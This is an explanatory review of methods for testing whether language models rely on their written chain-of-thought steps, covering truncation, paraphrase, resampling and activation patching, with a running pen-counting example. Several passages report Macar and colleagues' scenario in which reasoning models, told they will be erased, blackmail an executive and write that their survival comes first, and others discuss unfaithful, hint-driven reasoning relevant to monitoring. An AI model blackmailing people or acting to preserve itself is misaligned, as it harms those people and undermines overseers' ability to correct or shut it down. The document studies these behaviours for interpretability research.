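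- In *contradictory states*, the internal reading and the text disagree with high confidence.
- In *premature convergence*, the internal reading settles on the answer at least two steps before the text states it.
- In *silent error correction*, a run of disagreement ends without any written correction.

In the pen chain, hidden reasoning would be a jump in the probability of 81 right after "12 x 8 = 96", before the chain has mentioned 81. If the probability was already high when the model wrote "Let me check the boxes again", that sentence would be a confabulated step. Li and colleagues use the name as a label for the pattern and don't claim that such steps contribute nothing to the answer.

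To find out whether these steps matter, they cut each chain at a flagged step and asked for the answer. On the same chain, they also made a cut one or two steps away and another at a random step. The effect is the average over all chains of:

Δ = correct(flagged cut) − correct(control cut)

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A negative Δ means stopping at the flagged step hurt accuracy more than stopping at the control step. The comparison included only chains in which a single category was clearly present, which left too few cases of two of the five categories to test.

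| Category | Chains | Δ against a neighbouring cut | Δ against a random cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulated steps | 2,088 | +0.028 | +0.078 |
| Hidden reasoning | 410 | +0.046 | +0.161 |
| Contradictory states | 38 | −0.053 | −0.053 |

For hidden reasoning, the effect is more than three times as large when the control is a random cut as when it is a neighbouring one. Both comparisons use the same flagged cuts, so the whole difference comes from the controls. Subtracting one effect from the other shows that models were right 11.5 points more often after a neighbouring cut than after a random one.

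Li and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because they picked the flagged steps, but not the random ones, for their strong signal. Position probably matters as well. A random cut can fall near the start, before the model has worked anything out, while a neighbouring cut leaves nearly as much reasoning as the flagged one. Making both cuts in the same chain cancels differences in question difficulty. They argue that it also cancels differences in depth, but a random cut can still leave far more or far less of the chain than the flagged cut does.

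### Why the prediction failed

Both controls gave a positive Δ, although Li and colleagues had predicted a negative Δ for hidden reasoning. They had expected a sudden jump in the answer's probability to mark a computation the model needed, so that cutting the chain there would be especially harmful.

Their new explanation is that the answer becomes fixed at the jump. A cut just before the jump would leave enough text for the model to reach the answer again, and a cut just after it would remove only reasoning the model no longer needs. If so, cutting after the jump should look even less harmful, and they tested this by moving the cut.

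On the 73 chains where both cuts were possible, Δ against a neighbouring cut was −0.027 (not distinguishable from zero) with the cut before the jump and +0.137 with the cut after it. This supports the new explanation, although the sample is small and the explanation was proposed after the first result was known. Because moving the cut past a single jump can change the estimate this much, an experimenter should state whether the chain given to the model includes the flagged step.

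A truncation removes everything after the cut, so comparing two distant cuts doesn't isolate any one step. The most informative comparison is between the cuts just before and just after the step being tested. In the invented example from the first section, the model matched its full-chain answer 30% of the time with only the multiplication and 95% of the time with the subtraction as well. The subtraction therefore adds 65 percentage points when the model has to answer immediately, and the interruption is nearly the same in both conditions.

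Averages over different kinds of problems can also mislead. For confabulated steps, Δ against a neighbouring cut was +0.080 on logical-deduction puzzles and −0.003 on MATH-500. The puzzle result fits the idea that the later text is padding, but on MATH-500 a flagged cut was no less harmful than a neighbouring one.

### Replacing a step instead of cutting there

Li and colleagues also tested 1,733 chains by replacing only a confabulated step and leaving the rest of the chain in place. The replacement was text of the same length from a confabulated step in another problem's chain. As controls, they corrupted a step two places away and a random step that was not confabulated.

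Replacing the confabulated step lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. Replacing the neighbouring step lowered it by 2.0 points, and replacing the random step lowered it by 2.1. The two controls agree here, unlike in the truncation test. One likely reason is that every version of the chain loses the same amount of text, so the control step's position matters less.

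The evidence is too weak to support Li and colleagues' conclusion that the model actively ignores confabulated steps. The rest of the chain was intact, including any answer line, so the model could have read a step and still found what it needed elsewhere. Replacing the control steps lowered performance by only about 2 points, which suggests that few individual steps mattered much in this test. A generic line from another chain, such as a promise to check the work, may also fit better when it replaces a similar line than when it replaces a calculation.

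### Deleting a necessary step and an inert one

*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) offers a more careful way to match one deletion with another. It tests process reward models, which score each step of a written solution. A system can generate many solutions to a problem, combine the step scores for each, and pick the solution with the highest combined score. The tests therefore measure the scores and the choice of solution, and don't show whether the model that wrote a solution would change its answer.

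Zheng distinguishes two kinds of deletion. A necessary deletion removes a step whose absence leaves a gap in the argument that a reader can check immediately. An inert deletion leaves no such gap, for example because the step only restated something. Neither may change anything else in the text. Each necessary deletion is paired with an inert one from the same set of problems, matched approximately on difficulty, position in the solution and number of deleted tokens. Difficulty depends on how many of the generated solutions to the problem were correct. There are 200 pairs for each of two sets of mathematics problems.

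The measure is the difference between two rates:

Δ = (share of necessary deletions that raise the score) − (share of inert deletions that raise the score)

A scoring model that favors complete arguments should give a negative difference. The test needs inert deletions because removing any step can change the score for reasons unrelated to that step's content. Suppose a solution has three steps that each score 0.9, and the system multiplies the scores. The total is 0.73, and deleting any one step raises it to 0.81 if the other scores stay the same. If the test used only necessary deletions, a researcher could mistake this effect of length for insensitivity to missing logic.

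Zheng warns that the two deletions in a pair generally come from different questions. The pairing is therefore not a randomised experiment within one question, and matching alone can't remove every difference in meaning or difficulty. For example, a necessary step from a geometry problem and an inert step from an algebra problem may have the same length and relative position in the solution but differ in many other ways.

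An experimenter testing a model's own chain can often avoid this by making both deletions in the same chain. Long reasoning chains tend to contain repetition, so they should offer plenty of inert steps. But "necessary" and "inert" describe a step's role in the written argument, and the model may use the step differently. Zheng notes that deleting a logically necessary step can leave the final answer unchanged, and that deleting a restatement can change which solution the system picks. Similarly, a model might read the 96 from a restatement rather than from the multiplication. Deleting several inert steps one at a time is therefore safer. If deleting one of them changes far more answers than deleting the others, the model was probably using that step, and it should not serve as a control.

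### Checking that a paraphrase kept the meaning

A paraphrase is a valid control only if it preserves the content being tested. For each subject, Von Recum and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.1, compare 100 original chains with their paraphrases. It judged the reasoning equivalent in 98% of the science chains, 93% of the mathematics chains and 92% of the logic chains. The remaining paraphrases sometimes lost or altered subtle points.

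Faulty paraphrases are too rare to explain the whole fall in accuracy. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was 18 points less accurate after an early paraphrase than after a correct step by another model. If 7% of mathematics paraphrases were faulty and all of those led to wrong answers, they would account for less than half of that difference. Because the 7% comes from a sample of 100, the true rate could be as high as about 14%, but even that is too low to account for all 18 points. Faulty paraphrases should also be more common when there is more text to rewrite, yet the longest rewrites did the least harm.

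The judge compared the logic of the two chains, so it would probably have missed the removal of a phrase like "Hmm, let me check". An experimenter should count expressions of doubt separately, before and after paraphrasing. A script can also easily check that every number, variable and statement of the answer survives. For the multiplication step, the paraphrase has to contain 12, 8 and 96 in some form, and it should not contain 81.

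Whether the paraphrasing model has the question also matters. Lanham and colleagues withheld it, while von Recum and colleagues supplied it. With the question, the model may correct a mistake or add a missing inference without indicating the change, but without it, the model may misread an ambiguous step. For a short calculation, withholding the question seems safer, because the step should make sense on its own.

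### When the paraphrase changes answers too

If rewording the multiplication changes many answers, the experimenter should first read those paraphrases. Some may have lost a number or a qualification, and the experimenter can correct them and run them again. Throwing out only the paraphrases that changed the answer would bias the baseline towards zero, so all of them need the same check, preferably by someone who doesn't know which ones changed the answer.

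If the meaning is intact, the experimenter can paraphrase more lightly by rewording only the target step, which leaves the rest of the chain in the model's own style, and by asking the paraphraser to keep hedges and informal phrases. When the edit being tested is a corruption, a small change such as "8 x 12 = 96" can serve as the control, since it alters about as much text as changing 96 to 86.

A paraphrase that changes the model's answers can still be useful as a control if the target edit has the same wording. The experimenter could compare "Twelve boxes of eight pens make 96 pens" with "Twelve boxes of eight pens make 86 pens", letting the model write the rest each time. The two sentences differ by one digit, so any harm from the unfamiliar style should affect both.

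Testing the original wording with both numbers as well gives four conditions. Suppose the model answers 81 in 95% of runs with the original step and in 55% when only the number is changed, to 86. With the paraphrased wording, the figures are 80% and 42%. The paraphrase alone lowers the score by 15 points, while the false number lowers it by 40 points in the original wording and 38 in the paraphrase. These similar drops are good evidence that the model uses the number, regardless of any effect the wording has. If the false number had an effect in only one wording, the experimenter would have to report both results, because no single figure could describe how much the model relies on the step.

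When the paraphrase changes as many answers as the target edit and no closer control is available, the experimenter can't tell whether the model relied on the step, because two edits can change the same number of answers for different reasons.

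## Letting the model rewrite the step

Deletions, corruptions and paraphrases all leave the model with text it did not write. The experimenter needs a control to estimate how much the disturbance alone changed the answers, and a good control may not exist. Resampling avoids most of this problem because the model itself writes the replacement. The experimenter cuts the chain just before the step and has the model continue it many times. Some of the new chains will take a different step, and their answers show what happens without the original one.

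### How to resample a step

Take the longer pen chain, which opens with "Pens often come in boxes". To test "12 x 8 = 96", the experimenter would:

1. Keep the question and the line about boxes, and have the model finish the chain 100 times.
2. Keep the multiplication as well, and have the model finish the chain another 100 times.
3. From the first set, select the chains whose new step differs in meaning from the multiplication, such as "First, what is the question asking?"
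4. Compare the answers in the selected chains with the answers in the second set.

The model has to choose its words partly at random, as chatbots normally do, or all 100 continuations would be identical.

A language model continues from the text it has, with no separate record of where that text came from. A continuation with a different step is therefore one the model might have written on its first attempt, with no gap or change of style. Letting the model rewrite the step comes close to measuring p(c), the chance of answering 81 when the step's content is gone and the text is otherwise undisturbed, which no simple edit can do. The measurement isn't exact because other content replaces the step.

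### Turning the answers into a score

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, define the importance of a sentence Sᵢ as:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

A is the final answer when the chain keeps Sᵢ, and A′ is the final answer when the model continues from just before it. Tᵢ is the sentence the model writes in its place, and Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ means that the two differ in meaning. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q. It sums over every possible answer a:

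D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × ln[P(a) / Q(a)]

Suppose the model answers either 81 or 64. It answers 81 in 90% of continuations that include the multiplication and in 60% of those with a different step. The importance is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = −0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31. It would be 0 if the two distributions were identical.

The score is hard to interpret by itself. A fall from 65% to 35% is also 30 points, but its importance is only 0.19. If the model never answered 64 with the multiplication in place, the formula would divide by zero. The experimenter would have to add a small amount to the count for each answer, and the score would depend on that amount. Chance also pushes the score up, because the score can't be negative. With two possible answers and 100 continuations in each set, two sets drawn from the same distribution would score about 0.01 on average.

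The divergence also doesn't show whether a step made the original answer more or less likely. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* uses a signed measure called advantage, the share of continuations that reach the original answer with the step minus the share that do without it. In the pen example it is +0.30. The researchers applied it to a geometry problem in which the model twice suspected a mistake. Although the wording gave no sign of which remark mattered, a general one about the problem setup did not change the chance of reaching the final answer, while a similar one about the coordinates of one point raised it from about 52% to 94%.

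Whichever score an experimenter uses, reporting the two answer distributions beside it lets readers see both the size and the direction of the effect.

### The cost of resampling every step

Testing each sentence of a 150-sentence chain takes 15,000 continuations, at 100 per sentence. The continuations sampled after keeping one sentence also serve as rewrites of the next, so the experimenter doesn't need twice as many.

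The chains that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, or about 29 tokens per sentence. In a 150-sentence chain, a continuation from the first sentence produces the whole chain and one from the last produces only that sentence, so the average continuation is about 75 sentences long. Sampling 100 continuations from each sentence takes roughly 33 million tokens, about 7,500 times the length of the original chain. Deleting each sentence in turn and asking for an immediate answer would take 150 short replies.

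The computation required also grows with the square of the chain's length. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* used 50 continuations per step. With a reasoning model's thinking mode on, it excluded the roughly one-fifth of chains that had more than 600 steps. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also criticises resampling for the amount of computation it needs. Testing one step takes much less computation, at 200 continuations.

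Even with 100 continuations each, two success rates near 50% have to differ by about 14 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. *Legibility* gained precision by pooling neighbouring steps. It assumed that the chance of reaching the original answer stays flat for a while and then jumps, and looked for the jumps.

Macar and colleagues used another design to study how an 8-billion-parameter model judged job applicants. They generated 500 chains for each combination of resume and applicant name, continued each chain only once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences across chains. For one resume, remarks that the question was only whether to interview the applicant raised the rate of "yes" answers by 7.5 points. This design works well for identifying which kinds of remark matter, but not for testing one step in one chain.

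### Running out of tokens

Limiting the length of each continuation saves money but can create false results. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) cut chains from two small open models at various points and let the models continue with up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. The success rate sometimes jumped from one cut to the next. This could mean that the text in between contained a breakthrough, or that the later cut left little enough to write that the rest of the solution fit within the limit. When Bulut raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, one model solved the same problems from the first 16 tokens of its chain.

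As a control, Bulut had the models start again from the question with the same total number of tokens. Only one of 178 problem-model pairs met the strict criteria for a partial chain that a fresh start could not match. These criteria included a lead of at least 50 percentage points. In a smaller comparison, continuing the partial chain beat starting again in all nine cases where the token totals matched exactly, by a median of 31 points. So the partial chains were useful, but mostly because they saved tokens.

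On a hard problem, a step that shortens the remaining work can look essential if the experimenter counts continuations cut off by the length limit as wrong. The pen problem is too short for this to matter. The experimenter should set a generous limit and report how many continuations in each set reached it.

### Steps the model would have written anyway

After "Pens often come in boxes", the model might write the multiplication in 95 of 100 continuations. Bogdan and colleagues call such sentences overdetermined, because the context nearly forces the model to repeat them. Comparing all 100 continuations with the set that keeps the multiplication would give an importance close to zero, because the two sets are nearly the same.

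This is why they keep only continuations in which the new sentence has a different meaning. They say in an appendix that without this filter the measure may overestimate the importance of overdetermined sentences. It seems more likely to underestimate their importance, since including continuations that repeat the sentence brings the two distributions closer together.

In the pen example, the filter would leave five chains, so one answer would move the result by 20 points. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the score becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten chains. They also found that rewriting changed the meaning of calculations less often than that of plans or expressions of doubt. The filter therefore leaves the least data for calculations, which are often the steps an experimenter wants to test.

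To test whether two sentences differ in meaning, they used a small language model to represent each sentence as a list of numbers, then calculated the cosine similarity between the lists. A similarity of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. They counted two sentences as different if their similarity was below 0.8, the median similarity between the original sentences and their replacements. About half of all replacements in their data therefore counted as different, regardless of how often the meaning really changed. Macar and colleagues also used the median as their threshold, but they represented the sentences with another model, so the two studies may classify the same pair differently.

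Such a filter is risky for arithmetic. "12 x 8 = 86" differs from the original step by one digit, so the filter would probably treat it as a repetition and discard the most informative replacement. It might accept "Twelve boxes of eight pens make 96 pens" as a different step because little of the wording matches. For calculations, a script that compares the numbers is safer. For other steps, the experimenter should repeat the analysis with several thresholds and read a sample of pairs above and below each one.

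### Plans, calculations and answer lines

Bogdan and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten hard mathematics questions that it solved 25% to 75% of the time, using one correct and one incorrect chain for each. Plans and expressions of doubt had the highest average importance, well above calculations. The pattern was similar in an 8-billion-parameter model.

The order was different when they interrupted the chain after each sentence and asked for an immediate answer, as in Lanham and colleagues' early-answering test: calculations then changed the answers most. In one example, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Its reasoning first pointed to 20, because it counted four binary digits for each of the five digits and overlooked a leading zero. In sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, which led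 to the correct answer, 19.

Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at sentence 13, but early answering did not show it because the model had not yet done the conversion. Resampling is the better test here for finding where the chain turned towards its answer.

The low scores for calculations do not show that the model ignores them, because resampling compares a step with what the model would otherwise have said, not with its absence. If "10 boxes hold 80 pens" replaces "12 x 8 = 96", the model can add the 16 pens in the other two boxes and still answer 81. The multiplication then gets an importance score of zero, even if the model read the 96 directly from it in the original chain. Replacing a plan is more likely to lead the model to a different answer. Some of the difference in scores between plans and calculations may therefore reflect the available alternatives more than how much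 the model used each sentence.

The same comparison makes resampling much less sensitive to the answer line. In the fixed chains that Garcia tested, corrupting this line could change most of the answers. But when the model rewrites the line, the earlier steps have usually determined the answer, so the model writes the same line again. In Bogdan and colleagues' main experiment, sentences that stated the final answer had the lowest importance of any kind. But *Legibility is Not Interpretability* found that these sentences were often consequential in incorrect chains, and suggests that one small model, with its thinking mode off, often invented its wrong answer at the end.

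### Replacements written by the model and by others

Macar and colleagues provide the main evidence that it matters who writes the replacement. In their blackmail scenario, an AI assistant reads in company emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to erase the assistant that afternoon. They took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations from every sentence.

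The researchers inserted off-policy sentences, such as expressions of doubt or remarks about ethics, which they wrote by hand or took from another model's chains or the same model's chains in other contexts. For the on-policy version, they had the model write a batch of possible next sentences and selected those that expressed the intended meaning.

Off-policy sentences barely changed the blackmail rate and so understated the chain's influence, while resampled sentences eliminated blackmail in some cases. The pattern was similar in a second scenario, where the models tended to report misconduct, and when the researchers inserted sentences at random positions instead of the most important ones.

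The researchers also compared the 128 characters before each inserted sentence with the 128 characters after it. They recorded whether the model continued as before, acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan, or changed its plan. The table includes a parallel experiment on mathematics problems.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Acknowledged | Plan changed | Mathematics: no effect | Acknowledged | Plan changed |
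|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 26.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 25.9% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 28.9% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 12.6% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences had no effect 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for resampled ones. Most of the difference was because the models acknowledged resampled sentences more often. Resampled sentences changed the immediate plan only slightly more often, by less than 3 percentage points, but handwritten ones barely affected the final decision. The models evidently often returned to their earlier course, which would not show up in a test limited to the next sentence or two.

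The mathematics results reverse the order. Resampled sentences had no effect 32.3% of the time, the highest rate, and handwritten ones had the lowest. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context than changes of strategy do. However, they also scored each local effect from 0 to 5, and resampled sentences scored slightly higher, at 3.84 against 3.49. Because the two measures conflict, it would be unwise to assume that off-policy edits always understate influence, particularly since step-ablation tests usually use mathematics.

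### Style or relevance

In conference slides, Macar and colleagues suggest that a model corrects or ignores an off-policy sentence because it treats the text as "not me" or "not relevant". Their results favour the second explanation. Sentences that the same model had written in another context had no effect 27.6% of the time, slightly more often than those written by people or by other models. If the main problem were a foreign style, the model's own sentences should have had an effect more often than the others. This fits Napa and colleagues' finding that models detect edits to another model's chain about as well as edits to their own.

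Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent use the model's token probabilities to write more probable insertions, but these were still less effective than resampled sentences. An experimenter who chooses an edit for its low perplexity may therefore still underestimate an effect.

However, the comparison is harder to interpret because a sentence written for its context may have more relevant content as well as cause less disturbance. In one blackmail chain, the model speculates that the executive's mistress might have his passcode, and the resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", rejects that particular idea. One of the handwritten sentences, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", could refer to almost anything. Both sentences would pass a filter for expressions of doubt, but they make different claims.

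The larger effect of resampled sentences could therefore come partly from their content. To test this, another model could reword each resampled sentence while preserving its specific claim. If the reworded sentences changed the blackmail rate just as much, the better-fitting content would explain the difference. If their effect disappeared, the disturbance from unfamiliar wording would be the more likely explanation.

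### When the idea comes back

A model that skips the multiplication at one point may do it two lines later. Its answer will still be 81, so the importance formula will give the multiplication a low score, even though the model never reached the answer without it.

Macar and colleagues measure an idea's resilience, or how persistently it returns after resampling. They resample from the chosen sentence and search the new text for the closest match. If the match is similar enough to the original, they resample from the match, and they repeat this until no match is similar enough or they reach a maximum number of rounds. The resilience score is the number of rounds the idea survived.

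They then define a stricter measure of importance, which counts a continuation only if the idea never returns:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

The formula differs from the earlier one only in its condition, which now covers every sentence from position i to the end of the chain.

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to the blackmail chains, in which the models sometimes write that their survival comes first. These statements were the easiest kind to remove, usually disappearing within about one to four rounds. Their importance on the stricter measure was only about 0.001 to 0.003, so the models' decisions barely changed without them. Macar and colleagues conclude that such statements are more likely to be rationalisations than causes of the blackmail, though they don't regard this as definitive. Plans had a much larger effect, whereas all kinds of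 sentence had looked about equally important on the original measure.

### Selecting on what happens later

The stricter measure has a serious weakness because it selects continuations by what happens after the edit. Suppose 100 continuations of the pen chain start with a different step. In 90, the model multiplies later and answers 81. In the other 10, it never multiplies. It still reaches 81 by another route in 4 of these, but in the other 6 it misreads the question and answers incorrectly. The measure would compare the 40% success rate in those 10 chains with perhaps 95% when the multiplication is present. But in the 6 failures, the misreading caused both the missing multiplication and the wrong answer.

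The same objection applies to the high score for plans in the blackmail scenario. A sentence that proposes threatening the executive nearly states the decision. If the experimenter selects continuations without any such sentence, in most of them the model will have decided on something else, so a large difference in blackmail rates is almost guaranteed. The result for survival statements is harder to explain this way, since selecting continuations without them made almost no difference to the blackmail rate.

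Resampling each time the idea returns reduces this problem, because the experimenter replaces the sentence where it reappears instead of discarding the whole continuation. But if the model keeps producing the multiplication and the experimenter keeps rejecting it, the chain fills up with steps the model rarely takes, and the text can become unusual again even though the model wrote every sentence. A very resilient idea may also still be returning after the maximum number of rounds, and those continuations can't contribute to the estimate.

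An experimenter can show how much the selection matters by reporting the answers from all the continuations, from those in which the next step differs, and from those in which the idea never returns, along with the number of continuations in each set. If the effect appears only in the last set, and that set contains 10 of 100 continuations, as in the pen example, the evidence that the model relies on the step is weak.

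### Influence spread over many sentences

Removing one idea completely can still miss an influence that builds up over the chain. Macar and colleagues found such an influence when they gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. For each of 40 questions, they chose a chain that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its first sentence, then its first two, and so on, into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations each time.

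The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more of the chain. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible for the change. The copied sentences came from a different prompt, so transplanted text can keep its influence. It may have fitted here because the question was otherwise the same. Resampling the sentences one at a time would probably have made each one seem unimportant.

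## Changing activations or weights instead of the text

Resampling keeps the text natural, but the model generates the replacement step, so the experimenter can't test a particular replacement unless the model writes it. Activation patching lets the experimenter choose the replacement. It leaves the written chain unchanged and changes the values the model computes from it.

### How activation patching works

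A language model processes tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token and adds its results to a running total for that token, called the residual stream. When the model processes a later token, it can use the activations of earlier ones, which is how the 96 in the first line of the pen chain can affect the second line.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains activation patching with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and records the answer, "Rome". In a third run, the experimenter uses the Colosseum prompt again but overwrites some of the activations with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris", those activations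 carried information that matters for the answer.

For the pen chain, the experimenter could write a second version of the question with 7 pens per box, so that the model's first step is "12 x 7 = 84". They would save the activations at "84", insert them at "96" in the original chain and let the model write the rest. The text still contains 96, so it has no gap, odd layout or visible contradiction. A model that relies on the step should subtract 15 from 84 and answer 69, a flip to target.

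### Patching steps with a known target

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane built a task in which every patch has a predicted answer. In each prompt, they list facts about invented names, such as "The mentor of Vosk is Talim" and "The rival of Talim is Bren", and tell the model to follow a series of 2 to 6 links, or hops. Asked for the rival of Vosk's mentor, the model writes "Step 1: Talim", "Step 2: Bren" and "Answer: Bren". The model can't have learned the answer in training because the names are invented.

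For each step, they also wrote a counterfactual prompt with one fact changed. For example, when the prompt says that Vosk's mentor is Orlen, the model writes "Step 1: Orlen". They saved the residual stream at "Orlen" and inserted it at "Talim" in the original chain. The original prompt also contains "The rival of Orlen is Dask", so a model that uses the inserted name can find the predicted answer, Dask.

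For comparison, they also made an ordinary text edit to the same steps, replacing the written name, removing everything after it and letting the model continue. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. The main patch was at layer 8 of 36.

| Intervention | Answers that flipped to the predicted one |
|---|---|
| Edit the name in the text | 88.2% |
| Patch the name in the step | 76.9% |
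| Patch the fact in the prompt (positive control) | 83% |
| Insert the same activations at a random position outside the step | 11.3% |
| Patch after the model has answered | 0% |
| Insert a name from another problem | 1–15% (flips to the inserted name) |

The random-position control shows that most of the effect depends on where the activations are placed. The last control shows that the model doesn't just repeat whatever name it receives. The text edit had no comparable control, such as writing "Orlen" somewhere irrelevant in the chain, so nobody knows how many of the answers would have flipped anyway.

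Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compared the two tests step by step. For 111 steps, only text editing flipped the answer, and for 14, only patching did, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻¹⁵). They conclude that text editing overstates reliance by 11.4 percentage points and that monitoring schemes should treat text-editing scores as upper bounds.

### Whether text editing overstates reliance

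General disruption can't easily explain the extra flips, because Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also scored text edits by flip to target. A model confused by the edit might give any name in the prompt, but it would rarely answer Dask. A contradiction wouldn't explain the flips either, because a model that noticed the conflict between "Step 1: Orlen" and the facts in the prompt could correct the step and answer Bren, which would lower the text-editing score.

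The extra flips could still overstate reliance if the model uses a written name when it would otherwise have used information from elsewhere. But the gap could also mean that some patches failed. In the positive control, the experimenters patched the fact that the chain depends on and let the model rewrite the whole chain. Only 83% of the answers flipped, less than the text-editing score. If patching fails in about 17% of cases even when the model needs the content, the model could score 76.9% while relying on far more of the steps.

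Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat the positive control's 83% as the highest score the method could achieve and say that patching the steps reached about 96% of it, but their published rates give 93%. The 83% also isn't a strict ceiling, because the model has to write more of the chain after the control patch and has more chances to make a mistake.

Patches can fail for at least two reasons. First, the invented names can be up to three tokens long, and when the original and replacement differ in length, the patch covers only part of the name. Second, a patch at layer 8 leaves the lower layers unchanged, so the model can still read "Talim" from them when it processes later tokens. Patching a name at the bottom of the network is almost the same as editing the text, so an experimenter could patch there and see whether the gap closes. At layer 4, the score was 78.3%, only slightly higher than at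 layer 8.

The gap also varied with the number of hops, from 20.2 points with 2 hops to 6.6 with 6. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates reliance most on easy problems. Another possible explanation is that the last step already contains the final answer, which the model then repeats after "Answer:". Their tests must have included last steps, because they made 873 text edits and the 224 usable chains contained at most 724 steps other than last steps.

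Last steps make up half of a 2-hop chain and a sixth of a 6-hop chain. If the whole gap came from last steps, it would be three times as large with 2 hops as with 6, and the reported gaps of 20.2 and 6.6 are almost exactly in that ratio. This is only arithmetic on published averages, but it suggests that the two tests may give largely similar results for intermediate steps and differ mainly when the model can copy the answer, the answer-line problem that Garcia described. Separate results for last steps would show whether this is right.

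The smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 54.8% under patching and 67.6% under text editing. Its patching score fell from 68.4% on 2-hop problems to 29.7% on 6-hop problems. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane take this to mean that its steps become decorative as problems get harder. However, a flip to target requires the model to complete every later step correctly. This model produced a correct, properly formatted chain for only 120 of the 250 original problems, so it may often have read the patched step and then made a mistake. Its text-editing score was also below 50% on 6-hop problems, as one would expect if later mistakes were common.

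### Patches that are too small

A patch can also fail because the information is spread over more of the network than the experimenter changed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) took activations from runs with a chain and inserted them into runs without one, just before the answer. They patched attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. Patching one head at a time did not meaningfully shift the output towards what the model produced with a chain, but patching a selected set of heads together did. Inserting random activations into the same heads did not have this effect.

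The experiment used 32 arithmetic word problems and a model with half a billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about how information is spread in large models. Still, the failed patch would have misled the experimenters if they had stopped there. Patching the residual stream avoids part of this problem because it replaces the combined output of all the heads at that token. But it can miss information that the model has copied to other tokens, such as the punctuation after a name.

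### Off-distribution activations

A patched chain looks normal to a reader, but the model's internal state may be one that no text would produce. This concern dates back to early work on the method. Zhang and Nanda describe causal tracing, a 2022 version in which the experimenter corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to the model's representation of the key words. They suspected that the noise put the model off-distribution.

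Zhang and Nanda tested this with sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the right name, and on ordinary sentences they gave it an average of 58% of their attention. When noise was added to the second "John", the heads split their attention, with 26% on the right name and 21% on the other. When that "John" was replaced with "Mary" instead, the heads behaved normally and attended to "John", which was now the correct answer. The noise had therefore disrupted the copying mechanism as well as removing information. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping in similar words whenever possible.

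Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's patches are of this better kind, since the inserted activations come from the model's own reasoning about an ordinary prompt. Patching can still put the model in a state that no text would produce. In the patched pen chain, for example, the lower layers represent 96 at a position where the higher layers represent 84, and the question still implies 96.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows geometrically how normal activations from two examples can combine into an abnormal state. Suppose the normal values of a pair of activations fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal value of an example at the disc's right edge with the vertical value of an example at its top gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues also measured such departures in three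 common kinds of intervention on real models.

Some departures are harmless because they move the activation in a direction that doesn't affect the rest of the network. Others can produce the expected answer through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues describe a small network with three units, in which a positive total means class A. Normal class A inputs activate the first or second unit and give totals of 0.25 or 0.5, while normal class B inputs give zero. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class B input raises its total to 0.5, which means class A, but the whole increase comes from the third unit, which no normal input activates. The patch seems to confirm a theory about how the network identifies class A, even though it worked through a different mechanism.

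The obvious safeguard is to measure how far the patched activation lies from normal ones. Liu and Chen (2026) tested this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts but could respond to interventions. Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

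Each safeguard's score is how often it rated an intervention that used a planted pathway as more suspicious than a genuine one. Random guessing would score 0.5. When the model had to choose between "he" and "she", two common measures of distance scored only 0.21 to 0.46, so the interventions that used a planted pathway were often closer to normal activations than the genuine ones.

Checking the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen restricted each unit in those layers to its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. They also applied this check to models without planted pathways. No successful full patch, which replaces all the values at one layer and position, depended on out-of-range units for more than a typical margin between the two answers.

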